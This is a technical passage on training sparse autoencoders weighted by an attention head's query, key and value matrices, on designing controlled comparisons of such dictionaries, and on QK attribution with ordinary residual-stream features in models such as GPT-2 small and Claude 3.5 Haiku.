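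Results from Lorsa, a replacement layer, are more mixed. Lorsa rebuilds an attention layer from thousands of small units, each with a one-dimensional output. An appendix to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* reports how many of the original heads in Pythia-160M account for 90% of each unit. One head was enough for about half of the units, two for a quarter, and three or more for the rest. The main text puts the share of units spread across heads at only about 25%, which doesn't match these counts. In one example, two induction heads contributed almost equally to a unit that predicts "you" from an earlier occurrence.

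Ordinary dictionary features also seem to have specialised roles in attention. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* calls a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head of the next layer, the ten key features it attends to most would receive over 95% of its simulated attention. Few features qualified in any given head, but many qualified in at least one. Removing a specialist changed attention in the relevant head far more than removing a comparable feature did, with median ratios between 43 and 2,161. Each feature therefore appears to be a specialist in only a few heads. If so, a shared dictionary could work well, since each head would use its own small part of it.

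The case for one autoencoder per head rests more on the architecture. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* justifies its separate query autoencoders by arguing that heads operate independently and capture different aspects of the input. This is reasonable for steering a particular head, but heads can compute different queries from the same features of the residual stream.

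Single-head dictionaries can be simple when the head is simple. In *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, separate query and key autoencoders were trained for a previous-token head in a two-layer model. About five query features and four key features were active per token, and almost every feature stood for one position in the text. For an induction head in the same model, L0 was 110 for queries and 92 for keys, but most of these features hardly mattered in the example examined. After "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the reconstruction gave the correct next token a probability of 0.88. Removing one key feature, which marks tokens that follow "D", lowered the probability to 0.008. Keeping only that key feature gave 0.78. The key autoencoder, trained with plain squared error, had apparently used dozens of features on parts of the key that made little difference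 to this prediction. A score-weighted loss should reduce this waste even for a single head.

Twelve separate dictionaries for a layer would also learn many shared features several times, in slightly different directions, which a researcher would then have to match. A single dictionary avoids this, but its summed metric protects each head less. A compromise is to include only the heads involved in the behavior under study, such as the name movers and the heads that suppress copying, and to normalize each one by its variance. Keeping this group small helps, because even four heads can together read from GPT-2 small's whole residual stream. A separate dictionary makes more sense when the study is about only one head, or when the shared dictionary reproduces that head's scores much worse than the other heads' scores.

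## Testing whether the features are more faithful to a head

As of December 2026, no published work appears to compare residual-stream autoencoders trained on errors weighted by $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ with ones trained on plain squared error, so the case for the weighted loss rests on indirect evidence.

The closest related work is *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026). They estimated how much a change along each direction of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream affects the final layer on average. They then projected the activations onto the 1,536 most influential directions out of 2,304 and measured reconstruction error only along those. This amounts to using a metric matrix with eigenvalue 1 along the kept directions and 0 along the rest. On SAEBench, the projection helped slightly when the feature budget was very small and made no clear difference otherwise.

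This is weak support for a head's metric. The projection changed both the loss and the information available to the encoder, and the benchmark measures how well features capture labelled concepts, not attention.

### Why a small squared error proves little

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual stream with either an autoencoder's reconstructions or random points that had the same squared error. The reconstructions changed the model's next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, measured by KL divergence. The gap appeared in every layer, and shrinkage did not explain it. *Feature Integration Spaces* (2025) repeated the test and found a ratio of 2.99.

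Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found that much of this gap in damage between autoencoder errors and random errors came from the choice of random errors. Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary much more along some directions than others. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two random vectors drawn with the same covariance as real activations. In layer 6, these errors did about as much damage as the autoencoder reconstructions. The gap was generally smaller in other layers too, though it varied.

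For a single head, both kinds of random error have a simple expected cost. If $\ell^2$ is the mean squared length of the errors and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the activations, then

$$\text{no preferred direction: } \; \ell^2\, \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{768} \qquad\qquad \text{matched covariance: } \; \ell^2\, \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma)}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

With $M = W_Q^\top W_Q$, the quantity $\mathrm{tr}(M\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the head's queries. A covariance-matched error therefore loses the same fraction of the query variance as of the stream variance. If an ordinary dictionary loses 10% of the stream variance and 20% of the query variance, its errors remove twice as much query variance as covariance-matched noise of the same size. If it loses only 5% of the query variance, it already preserves the queries better than the stream as a whole. This comparison is worth making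 before training a new dictionary, because a weighted loss has less room for improvement in the second case.

Real reconstruction errors are also far from random. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and over 90% of its norm. Larger autoencoders mostly reconstruct poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones. A head that uses information in one of those contexts could lose it every time, even if the average error is low.

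Explained variance can also hide a large absolute error when the activations vary a lot. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log from February 2026, compares autoencoders for the middle layers of two Pythia models, with eight active features per token. The Pythia-70M autoencoder explained 81% of the variance, and its reconstructions raised the model's cross-entropy loss by 66%. The Pythia-410M autoencoder explained 96% but raised the loss by 77%. The larger model's activations had about 18 times the variance, so a larger absolute error was still a smaller percentage of it. The difference between the two loss increases was well within the statistical uncertainty, but the Pythia-410M result still suggests that an autoencoder can explain nearly all the variance and raise the loss substantially.

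A dictionary can reconstruct its inputs well without containing the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

### Feature occlusion

An autoencoder can also miss a signal the head uses when a slightly larger one hides it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) call this feature occlusion in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They found it in GPT-2 small, in the queries of head 0 in layer 10, a name mover head, on sentences like the one about Mary and John.

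At the last token, these queries contain information about both the name to predict (Mary) and the repeated name (John). Removing the information about either name changed the difference in log-probability between Mary and John by about 0.5. Makelov and colleagues trained autoencoders on these sentences with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The autoencoders consistently learned clear features for individual names when they were the name to predict, but few for names when they were the repeated one.

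To find out why, Makelov and colleagues averaged the queries for each name in each role to get a reference direction. The directions for the name to predict were slightly longer. As they subtracted a larger fraction of these directions from the queries, the autoencoders found more features for the repeated name. A toy model with random directions of similar lengths behaved much the same way.

Makelov and colleagues found this occlusion even though they trained on the head's queries, where $W_Q$ had already removed the parts of the residual stream that don't affect the queries. The simplest weighted loss, which weights the residual-stream error by $W_Q$, measures error in the same query space and could hide the same features.

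A score-weighted loss might help, since it also accounts for the keys. Suppose losing the information about Mary adds 1.2 to the squared query error and losing the information about John adds 1.0. If the keys are twice as large along the directions for John, the corresponding squared score errors are 1.2 and 4.0. But the keys could just as easily be larger along the directions for Mary, which would make the occlusion worse. No metric removes the problem entirely, because when features are scarce, the signal whose loss adds less error is always at risk.

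### Features chosen without attention in view

In the most relevant experiment on real attention layers, Jermyn and colleagues passed an ordinary autoencoder's features through single heads. They found these features harder to interpret than those of single-head transcoders, and mostly no more accurate. One encoder fed two decoders, one that reconstructed the original activations and one that predicted the attention layer's output. Training alternated between the two tasks on the same texts, but only the reconstruction task updated the encoder.

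Many of the resulting features attended broadly, and others mixed several meanings. They predicted the layer's output somewhat better than the transcoders' features did, but only at very low L0 and high error. In a more lenient comparison, Jermyn and colleagues ran each ordinary feature through the head that moved it most in a given context. The features of regular transcoders looked only somewhat cleaner than these.

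So, as a weighted loss assumes, the features that best reconstruct the stream are probably not the best ones for describing what attention does with it. The experiment doesn't show whether reweighting would close the gap, because the transcoders' encoders learned from a different target, whereas a weighted autoencoder keeps the same target and changes how much each error counts. The transcoders also took the original attention patterns as given, so their features didn't need to explain the queries and keys.

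The exception at low L0 counts slightly against the weighted loss, which should help most when few features are active. But both methods had high error in that range, so the exception may have little bearing on dictionaries that anyone would use.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A direct test would be to train several dictionaries that differ only in their loss. Comparing only a plain dictionary with a weighted one would not be enough, because the weighted one could do better for reasons unrelated to the head.

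| Dictionary | What it controls for |
|---|---|
| Plain squared error | The usual default |
| The head's metric $M$ | The loss under test |
| A rotated metric $U M U^\top$, with $U$ a random rotation | The effect of any equally uneven weighting |
| The metric of another head in the same layer | Gains that any head's matrices would give |
| The head's metric, with random decoder directions that never train | Gains that do not require learned features |

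The control that uses the other head's metric is easy to leave out, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) shows why such a control matters. Li and Subramani looked for the heads and multilayer perceptrons that matter to each of six tasks. Removing the components for other tasks hurt a task nearly as much as removing its own. The difference was only 0.7 percentage points of accuracy with one way of selecting components and 5.4 with another. Comparing only with random removal would have made the components seem specific to their task, because removing them usually did more damage than removing the same number of random ones.

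Autoencoders with random decoder directions are hard to beat in some tests and easy to beat in others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, baselines with random directions or random activation patterns matched fully trained autoencoders on interpretability, so readable features are poor evidence that a new loss is better. When Makelov and colleagues used features to edit names and positions in a model's internal representation of a sentence, autoencoders with untrained decoders did much worse than ordinary ones trained on the same sentences, though about as well as ones trained on general web text.

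All the dictionaries need the same L0, width and training data. A TopK encoder makes L0 easy to match, although fewer than $k$ features can be active if some of the $k$ largest activations are zero. Live features should be counted separately, since the loss may change how many features a dictionary needs, as it seemed to with the bilinear dictionaries.

A comparison between equally trained dictionaries can still mislead if the training is too short. In the research log on Pythia, with 32 active features and 10 million training tokens, reconstructions raised the loss by 27% in the 70M model and 29% in the 410M model. With 100 million tokens, the order reversed, with increases of 10% and 8%. A similar reversal could occur with a weighted loss, because the dictionary is slow to learn the directions that only the ridge term covers. Testing each dictionary at several points during training would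 show whether the ranking has settled.

Each loss also needs several random seeds and its own learning rate. Using a learning rate from earlier work on plain squared error biases the comparison in favor of the plain dictionary.

### Replacing one input at a time

The reconstruction should first enter a single head, with every other head and layer receiving the original stream. A head uses its input in three ways, and replacing them separately shows where the damage occurs. With $\hat{x}$ as the reconstructed normalised input, and with biases omitted, the three replacements are

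$$\text{query: } \frac{(W_Q \hat{x}_i) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}} \qquad \text{key: } \frac{q_i \cdot (W_K \hat{x}_j)}{\sqrt{64}} \qquad \text{value: } W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} W_V \hat{x}_j$$

In the first two runs, replacing the query or key input gives new scores, which softmax turns into a new attention pattern. In the third, replacing the value input keeps the original pattern and changes only what the head copies. A fourth run replaces all three inputs together, because query and key errors can reinforce or cancel each other.

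Four measurements follow the error from the head to the model's output:

1. **Score error.** Let $\varepsilon_{ij}$ be the error in each score. Subtracting each query's mean first removes the shifts that softmax ignores:

$$E_{\text{score}} = \frac{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} (\varepsilon_{ij} - \bar{\varepsilon}_i)^2}{\sum_i \sum_{j \le i} (s_{ij} - \bar{s}_i)^2}$$

2. **Pattern KL.** This is the KL divergence of the new pattern from the original. The average can hide rare failures, so the worst 1% of queries should be reported too.
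3. **Output error.** This is the squared error in the head's output after $W_O$, divided by the variance of that output.
4. **Final loss.** This covers both the change in cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the model's original predictions.

The last two quantities can give conflicting results. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose reconstructions let the model predict the next token better than its original activations did. But at 64 active features, the KL divergence from the original predictions was about 4.5 times as high as with a TopK autoencoder. A reconstruction that improves the model isn't faithful to it, so the KL divergence is the better measure here.

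Replacing one head's input with its reconstruction often has a tiny effect on the final loss, and other heads can compensate. Replacing the input with its average value gives a baseline for comparison. If the average raises the loss by 0.010 nats and the reconstruction raises it by 0.002, the reconstruction does a fifth as much damage as removing all the information in the input.

Makelov and colleagues also run the opposite test, to see whether the model can still do the task with what the dictionary leaves out. They replace the activation with the average reconstruction plus the reconstruction error. One can test a head the same way, by feeding it this vector and checking whether it still attends to the right name. If it does, the dictionary has missed something the head uses, however good the reconstruction looks. The normalisation scale has to stay frozen, because otherwise layer normalisation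 would stretch the leftover vector to full length.

Some of the texts should be ones that were not used for training, setting the weights or choosing which features to study. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can behave quite differently on broad text than on a specific dataset, so both kinds are necessary. For a name mover, the broad set could be web pages and the specific set could be sentences with two names. Pairs such as Mary and Martha should be harder than Mary and John, because the dictionary has to preserve a smaller difference.

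Testing on held-out heads is most useful when a dictionary is trained for a group of heads. If six heads contribute to the loss, testing on two others with similar roles can show whether the features describe a shared computation or just fit those six. For a dictionary trained on one head, testing on the other heads in the layer mainly shows how much specialising to that head worsens performance on the others.

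### Checking features by intervention

Low errors show that a reconstruction carries the right information, but testing the features themselves requires changing them. The cleanest test is to subtract one feature's contribution from the original activation and leave the rest unchanged, including the part the dictionary failed to reconstruct. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) uses this kind of intervention to study how the effects of features combine.

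Suppose a feature with activation $z_a$ and direction $d_a$ is active at the query position. With a frozen normalisation scale, removing it changes the score for position $j$ by exactly

$$\Delta s_{ij} = -\frac{z_a\, (W_Q d_a) \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{64}}$$

If the measured change matches this prediction, the code is correct. The match doesn't show whether the feature is a good one, because the formula holds for any direction, including a random one, with any activation. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, however, ignores normalisation when it computes a feature's query vector, so comparing such predictions with the real model tests that approximation.

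A more informative test uses the feature's description. A person or language model describes the feature from one set of texts. Someone else, who sees only that description and a new text, then predicts which token will lose attention when the feature is removed. They should also predict which token will gain attention, since the weights must still add up to one. As a control, the test is repeated with another active feature whose removal changes the query by a vector of the same length, but whose description is unrelated to the head's choice of token.

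*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) gives examples of why the features need this kind of control. Strengthening features with strong steering effects raised attention to the correct answer in most heads of a later layer that matters to the task. Strengthening a feature with high mutual information but a weak steering effect raised attention less and lowered it more often. Some features with strong steering effects also lowered attention to the answer in many heads of the next layer, so a result for one layer's heads doesn't necessarily hold for another's.

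QK attribution makes predictions about pairs of features, which require a slightly different test. Let $a$ be the contribution of one feature to the query and $b$ the contribution of another to the key. Four scores are needed: the original, one without $a$, one without $b$ and one without either. Multiplying out the dot products gives

$$s - s_{-a} - s_{-b} + s_{-a,-b} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\sqrt{64}}$$

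which is the term that QK attribution assigns to the pair. This is again an identity when the scale is frozen. But after softmax, the same four runs show how much of the head's attention really depends on the two features occurring together.

Ma and colleagues offer a useful baseline for such combined effects. They take the 16 most active features on a prompt and mix their contributions by a rotation that leaves the total unchanged. They then remove many subsets of the original or mixed contributions and compare the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect on the model's behavior. The sum matched the joint effect better for the original features in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the sum left about 2% of the variation unexplained with the original features and 12% with the mixtures. Across six matched autoencoders, better reconstruction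 did not reliably come with better additivity.

For one head, the comparison has to use the attention pattern or the output. Query-side contributions to an attention score always add up exactly, so the rotated mixtures would do as well as the features if the comparison used scores.

One can also count how many features must change to move attention from one name to another. Makelov and colleagues needed to swap only one feature with directions computed from labelled names, which provides a ceiling on performance. With autoencoders trained on general text, they often had to change 32 or more to get a noticeable effect. They chose which features to change by plain distance to the desired activation, which would favor a dictionary trained on squared error. A fairer rule would choose, for every dictionary, the features that bring the attention pattern closest to the desired one.

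Finally, some of the head's score will always come from the reconstruction error, the part of the input that the dictionary leaves out. Karvonen notes that this error is often among the most important contributors when researchers trace a model's behavior through autoencoder features. Reporting the error's share of the head's scores shows how much the features leave unexplained.

### What would count as a real gain

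A weighted dictionary should nearly always win on the metric it was trained on. Let $A$ be the best dictionary for plain squared error and $B$ the best for the weighted loss, with the same size and sparsity. Then by definition

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}(B) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{weighted}}(A), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}(A) \le \mathcal{L}_{\text{plain}}(B)$$

Whether $B$ achieves a lower weighted loss shows whether training worked, but not whether the features are better.

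Which tests count as independent evidence depends on the training loss. Pattern KL is a reasonable but biased test for a dictionary trained on projected errors, because accurate queries and keys tend to give accurate patterns. A dictionary trained on pattern KL itself needs to be tested on new kinds of text and with interventions instead. There is reason for caution, because Lee and Heimersheim found that features from end-to-end training had no more effect on the model's output than ordinary features.

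The benefit of weighting is also easier to judge in active features than in nats. If a weighted dictionary with 32 active features matches a plain one with 64, weighting has halved the number of features a researcher must consider on each token. If the plain dictionary needs only 35 to match it, using the plain one would be simpler.

The following results are invented. They cover four dictionaries for one name mover head and are averaged over several seeds. The weighted dictionary was trained on projected query, key and value errors. In all rows about the head, its three inputs are replaced together, except in the row for the queries alone.

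| Invented measurement | Plain, 32 active | Weighted, 32 active | Rotated metric, 32 active | Plain, 64 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream variance lost | 12% | 21% | 22% | 8% |
| Query variance lost | 15% | 4% | 21% | 9% |
| Score error | 14% | 5% | 20% | 9% |
| Pattern KL, web text (nats) | 0.060 | 0.036 | 0.084 | 0.038 |
| Pattern KL, two similar names (nats) | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
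| Output error | 18% | 9% | 25% | 11% |
| KL of final predictions (nats) | 0.0020 | 0.0018 | 0.0027 | 0.0014 |
| Pattern KL, neighbouring head (nats) | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Correct predictions about interventions | 62% | 64% | 55% | 63% |

The drop in lost query variance from 15% to 4% is automatic, because the training loss included query errors. The loss also included key errors, so the lower score error follows almost directly.

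On web text, pattern KL fell by 40%, to about the level that the plain dictionary reached with twice as many active features. The rotated metric did worse than plain squared error, so this reduction depends on the head's own directions and not just on uneven weighting. The improvement would be useful to someone who wants a compact description of where the head attends in ordinary text.

The improvement from the weighted loss doesn't extend to the sentences with two similar names. If the results there varied by 0.03 nats between seeds, the difference between 0.30 and 0.28 would be within the noise, whereas doubling the number of active features clearly helped. The training text may have contained too few choices between similar names for the weighted loss to preserve what distinguishes them.

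The intervention results are also about equal, at 62% and 64%. The weighted dictionary reconstructs the head's input more efficiently, but its features are no better for predicting how the head responds to changes in them. A researcher studying how the head chooses between names would have little reason to prefer it, especially because it raised the neighbouring head's pattern KL by 60%.

The conclusion would be different if the weighted dictionary had reached 0.15 nats on the similar names and 75% correct predictions, with consistent results across seeds. Reaching 0.15 nats would beat a plain dictionary that has twice as many active features, on text that the loss was not tuned for. Reaching 75% correct predictions would show that the descriptions had become more useful, which no reconstruction loss guarantees.

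## What head-targeted dictionaries give up, and what an ordinary dictionary already offers

Without a ridge term, a loss built from one head's matrices leaves the unread part of each decoder column free to be anything. Let $R$ be the stacked query, key and value maps from the weighted loss, $d$ a column, and $u$ any unread direction, so that $Ru = 0$. On a token where the feature has activation $z$, replacing $d$ by $d + u$ changes the error from $e$ to $e - zu$, and

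$$\lVert R(e - zu) \rVert^2 = \lVert Re - z\,Ru \rVert^2 = \lVert Re \rVert^2$$

The loss is the same on every token, however long $u$ is.

The sparsity rule removes some of this freedom, but it does not recover the direction that the model itself uses. If columns have unit length, a larger component in the unread directions leaves a smaller one in the read directions, and the activation must grow to compensate. An L1 penalty therefore pushes the unread component towards zero, while TopK does not and can leave much of it near its random starting value.

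The column can match a concept's true direction exactly in the dimensions the head reads and still be far from it overall. For a rough estimate, suppose a quarter of the true direction's squared length lies in the 192 dimensions the head reads, as it would for a random direction, and that training recovers this part exactly. The column's cosine similarity with the true direction is then about 0.25 if the rest of the column is random, and 0.5 if the rest is zero.

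### Steering, comparison and tracing

Steering means adding a feature's direction to the residual stream to change what the model does. If the feature's column has unit length and the part the target heads don't read is random, adding five units of the feature also adds a random vector of length about 4.3. Any other component that reads those directions will respond to it.

One can avoid this by steering inside the head. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* intervenes on query vectors for a related reason, in the hope that they allow sharper control than the model's general state. But some useful effects of steering pass through other parts of the model, and an edit confined to one head could not produce them. According to *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, the features that at first lowered attention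 to the correct answer strengthen other helpful features, which redirect attention to the answer in a later layer.

Comparing features between heads has the same problem. Suppose two heads read unrelated 192-dimensional subspaces, and each has a dictionary whose columns are zero outside its own subspace. Even if both dictionaries represent the same concept perfectly, the two columns have a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. It is better to correlate the features' activations over many tokens, because that doesn't involve the decoder.

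Tracing a feature back to the components that wrote it is harder to rescue. Kamath and colleagues use attribution graphs, whose nodes are features and whose edges estimate how much one feature contributes to another. Take a source feature with activation $a_s$ and column $v_s$, and a target in the next layer with activation $a_t$ and column $v_t$. Head $h$ contributes

$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h$$

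to the edge, where $A^h$ is its attention from the target's position to the source's. If $v_t$ contains an arbitrary $u$, the edge changes by $a_s a_t (u^\top W_O^h W_V^h v_s) A^h$, which could exceed the real contribution. The same error spoils any attempt to work out how a multilayer perceptron responds to the feature, since its input weights also multiply the whole column.

The ridge term fixes the columns, and it can be very small. Let $P$ project onto the unread directions and $D_u$ hold the unread parts of all the columns. For given activations $z$, and leaving aside the rule on column length, the only part of the loss that depends on $D_u$ is

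$$\varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}\, \lVert P(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) - D_u z \rVert^2$$

This is an ordinary linear regression of the unread part of the stream on the activations, and its solution is the same for every positive $\varepsilon$. The size of $\varepsilon$ matters only because it affects which activations the encoder learns. One could instead omit the ridge, freeze the encoder after training, and fit $D_u$ by regression on a sample of activations.

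However, regression also captures whatever tends to occur with a feature, which may not be part of the concept. Suppose a feature marks the correct option in a multiple-choice question, and such options almost always follow a letter in brackets. Unless another active feature accounts for the brackets, the column will include some of their direction, and steering with it will add that direction along with the concept. Ordinary autoencoders have this problem too, but their encoders are at least trained to reconstruct the whole stream.

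### When two concepts become one feature

If a head doesn't read the difference between two concepts' directions, its queries, keys and values are the same for both. As long as the concepts never occur on the same token, one feature can replace both without changing L0 or the weighted error, which frees a slot in the dictionary. The merged feature describes the head correctly, but anyone who interprets it as one of the model's concepts will be wrong.

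A dictionary trained only on a name mover head's keys could merge Mary and John into a single feature for names. This feature would largely explain where the head attends, but not which name it copies. Adding the value term should separate the names, because the head's values have to encode which name to copy. The value term would not separate two concepts that the head attends to and copies in the same way.

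The ridge only weakly discourages merging. Suppose two equally common concepts have unit directions with the same read part, and perpendicular unread parts that each hold 75% of the squared length. A merged column would average the unread parts, leaving a squared error of 0.375 on each token. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this adds 0.00375 to the loss. Merging is worthwhile if the freed slot can reduce the head's own error by more than that on equally common tokens.

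Some merging is harmless or even helpful, because ordinary dictionaries often split one concept into several close directions. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary. The mean was 0.166 higher with plain squared error than with end-to-end training, and 0.04 higher than with end-to-end training that also reconstructs later layers. Features from the version that reconstructs later layers were at least as interpretable as the ordinary ones, so it seems to have lost near-duplicates rather than useful distinctions. But its loss covered everything after the autoencoder, while a loss based on one head also discards distinctions that matter to the rest of the model.

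A simple check for merging is to run an ordinary dictionary on the tokens where the weighted feature is active. If those tokens fall into two groups with different ordinary features, the weighted feature probably covers two concepts. Someone who trains a head-targeted dictionary will therefore often want an ordinary one as well.

The features may also be harder to name. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* classifies a feature as semantic if its weights tie it to a coherent group of tokens, such as spellings of the same word. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma-2 models passed the output-side version of this test. In most layers, the features that failed had higher attention scores on average and were overrepresented among the highest scores. Early layers of Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse for features tied to input tokens. If the pattern in most layers also holds for dictionaries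 aimed at attention, they may contain more features that no short list of tokens can describe.

### The price of many dictionaries

GPT-2 small has 144 heads. Training a dictionary of 16,384 features for each head would produce about 2.4 million features to label, compared with 197,000 for one dictionary per layer. The training is manageable in a model this small, as Friedman and colleagues showed for the heads' outputs. For the inputs, they used existing residual-stream dictionaries. Such dictionaries often come with labels or example texts, which a new head-targeted dictionary lacks.

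Sharing one encoder across heads reduces the number of features. The encoder reads the stream, and each head has its own small decoder for its queries, keys and values. Because the heads share features, a feature's label applies to every head. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) also shares its dictionaries across a layer's heads. But with 16,384 features on each side, its 12 tables of feature pairs would have 3.2 billion entries, and the paper warns that this could limit the method in larger models.

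The best test of a shared encoder comes from *Weights Read and Write Features*. Its encoder feeds a decoder that rebuilds the residual stream and also switches simple components of a weight matrix on and off. With $y$ as the matrix's true output and $r$ as the stream, the loss is

$$\lVert y - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \lVert r - \hat{r} \rVert^2$$

The first term resembles a projected error and the second resembles a ridge term, but here each has its own decoder. The paper compares this with a transcoder, which has no stream decoder. In one test, a language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and had to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would do 20% of the time.

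| Matrix | Shared encoder | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron input, GPT-2 small | 68% | 54% |
| Multilayer perceptron output, Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 29% |
| Attention output, Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 60% |

Rebuilding the stream seems to have helped with the two perceptrons but not with the attention matrix, where the difference is within the error bars. The designs also differ in how their components read the input, so the extra term may not explain all of the gain. The shared encoder was better for editing in the case of the attention matrix. With it, removing the components behind a single target feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random ones, compared with 2.5 times with the transcoder. None of these comparisons used a query or key matrix.

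A shared encoder's one serious limit is that its few active features per token must represent both the residual stream and what every head reads from it, so a signal that matters to one head can still be left out.

Briefly fine-tuning an ordinary autoencoder on a head's metric would keep most of the existing labels if the features don't drift. Correlating each feature's activations before and after fine-tuning shows which labels still apply, and features with a low correlation need new ones. Karvonen's final fine-tuning stage, on the model's output, took 25 million tokens, one twentieth of a 500-million-token training run. That is little training for one head, but fine-tuning separately for all 144 heads would take 3.6 billion tokens, about as many as seven full runs. A short stage may also do little for a signal that has no feature in the original dictionary, since fine-tuning can adjust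 existing directions more easily than it can find new ones.

### QK attribution

The alternative is to leave the dictionary alone and apply the head's matrices afterwards. Kamath and colleagues use ordinary residual-stream autoencoders in this way to explain attention scores. The calculation has four steps:

1. Write the head's input at both positions as a sum of active features, a constant bias and the reconstruction error: $x_i = \sum_a z_a^i d_a + b + e_i$.
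2. If the dictionary describes the stream before normalisation, pass each part through the normalisation first, with its scale frozen so that the parts still add up.
3. Multiply out the dot product. With $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$, the score is

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{64}} \Big( \sum_a z_a^i d_a + b + e_i \Big)^{\!\top} \Omega\, \Big( \sum_c z_c^j d_c + b + e_j \Big)$$

4. Sort the resulting terms by size and read the labels of the features in the largest ones.

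The terms with $b$ include the head's query and key biases. If 50 features are active at each position, each position has 52 parts (the features, $b$ and the error), so the score has $52 \times 52 = 2{,}704$ terms, of which 2,500 are pairs of features. The terms add up exactly to the score, however poor the dictionary is, because the error is one of the parts.

The following invented example has one feature on each side and a total score of 6.

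| Query side | "Correct answer" feature | Key bias | Key error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Multiple choice" feature | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Query bias | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Query error | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.2 |

The largest term indicates that the head attends to correct answers when the text is a multiple-choice question. The query bias adds 1.5, so the head attends somewhat more to correct answers whatever the query. The terms that include an error add up to 1.2, a fifth of the score.

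If the dictionary describes the normalised input and the model has no rotary encoding, the terms in the key bias column are the same for every key. They therefore cancel in the softmax and don't help explain why the head attended to this position. The query bias terms do help, because they depend on the key's features.

A model has many heads, so researchers also have to know which ones to examine. The edge formula above gives each head's share of a connection between two features. Kamath and colleagues call this share the head loading, and they compute it only between adjacent layers. Across several layers, information can pass through a different head in each layer or skip the layer. In a model with 12 heads per layer, that gives 13 routes through one layer and about 4.8 million through six.

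Multi-token transcoders and autoencoders on the attention layers' outputs also avoid these long routes, but Kamath and colleagues rejected them because their errors accumulated from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs. Residual-stream autoencoders have a drawback too, since the calculated effects through multilayer perceptrons are no longer linear and may hold only for the text under study.

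### Aunt Sally and multiple choice

Kamath and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier attribution graph had shown that the model copied the name from its first appearance, but not why it attended there.

QK attribution found two overlapping reasons. The relevant heads attend to names in general, and also specifically to names of aunts and uncles. The second reason requires the first "Sally" token to carry the information that it follows "Aunt", which other heads had moved there by matching query features for first names with key features for titles that come before names.

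To test the explanation, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles on "Sally", but only in the keys of the relevant heads. The model then stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads, possibly because later heads compensated. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough.

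In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", query features for "Mary" matched key features for the token after "Mary", and features for aunts' and uncles' names matched each other. These two kinds of match contributed independently, with little interaction between them. A single query direction paired with a single key direction could not produce this pattern, so a weighted dictionary would need at least two features on each side here, however well it fitted the head.

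In another test, the model had to choose whether World War II ended in 1776, 1945 or 1865. The heads that selected the answer matched a "correct answer" feature in the keys with both the query bias and query features for multiple-choice questions. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" feature on 1945 and added it to another option, the model switched its answer to that option.

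They could not work out how the "correct answer" feature arose. Some of its input came from features on the 1945 token that represent 1945 as the year the war ended, and some came from features in the question about the end of the war. Error terms obscured the contributions from other tokens, so they could not see the most interesting step, in which the model compares an option with the question.

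A head-weighted loss might help in such a case, but only if it targets the right head. Replacing $a_s v_s$ with an error vector in the edge formula gives the error's contribution through each head. If most of that contribution passes through one head, fine-tuning the dictionary on that head's value error could turn some of the error into features. The heads that later select the answer would be the wrong target, since their features were already clear. This use of the loss is untested, and part of the error may have no sparse description.

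Ordinary features were also enough to explain how the model checks simple statements, such as that a banana is yellow. Kamath and colleagues found one set of heads that attends from the color to the banana when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. They had instead expected the model to work out the banana's color and compare it with the stated one. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished correct from incorrect sums.

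### Rules and steering from ordinary features

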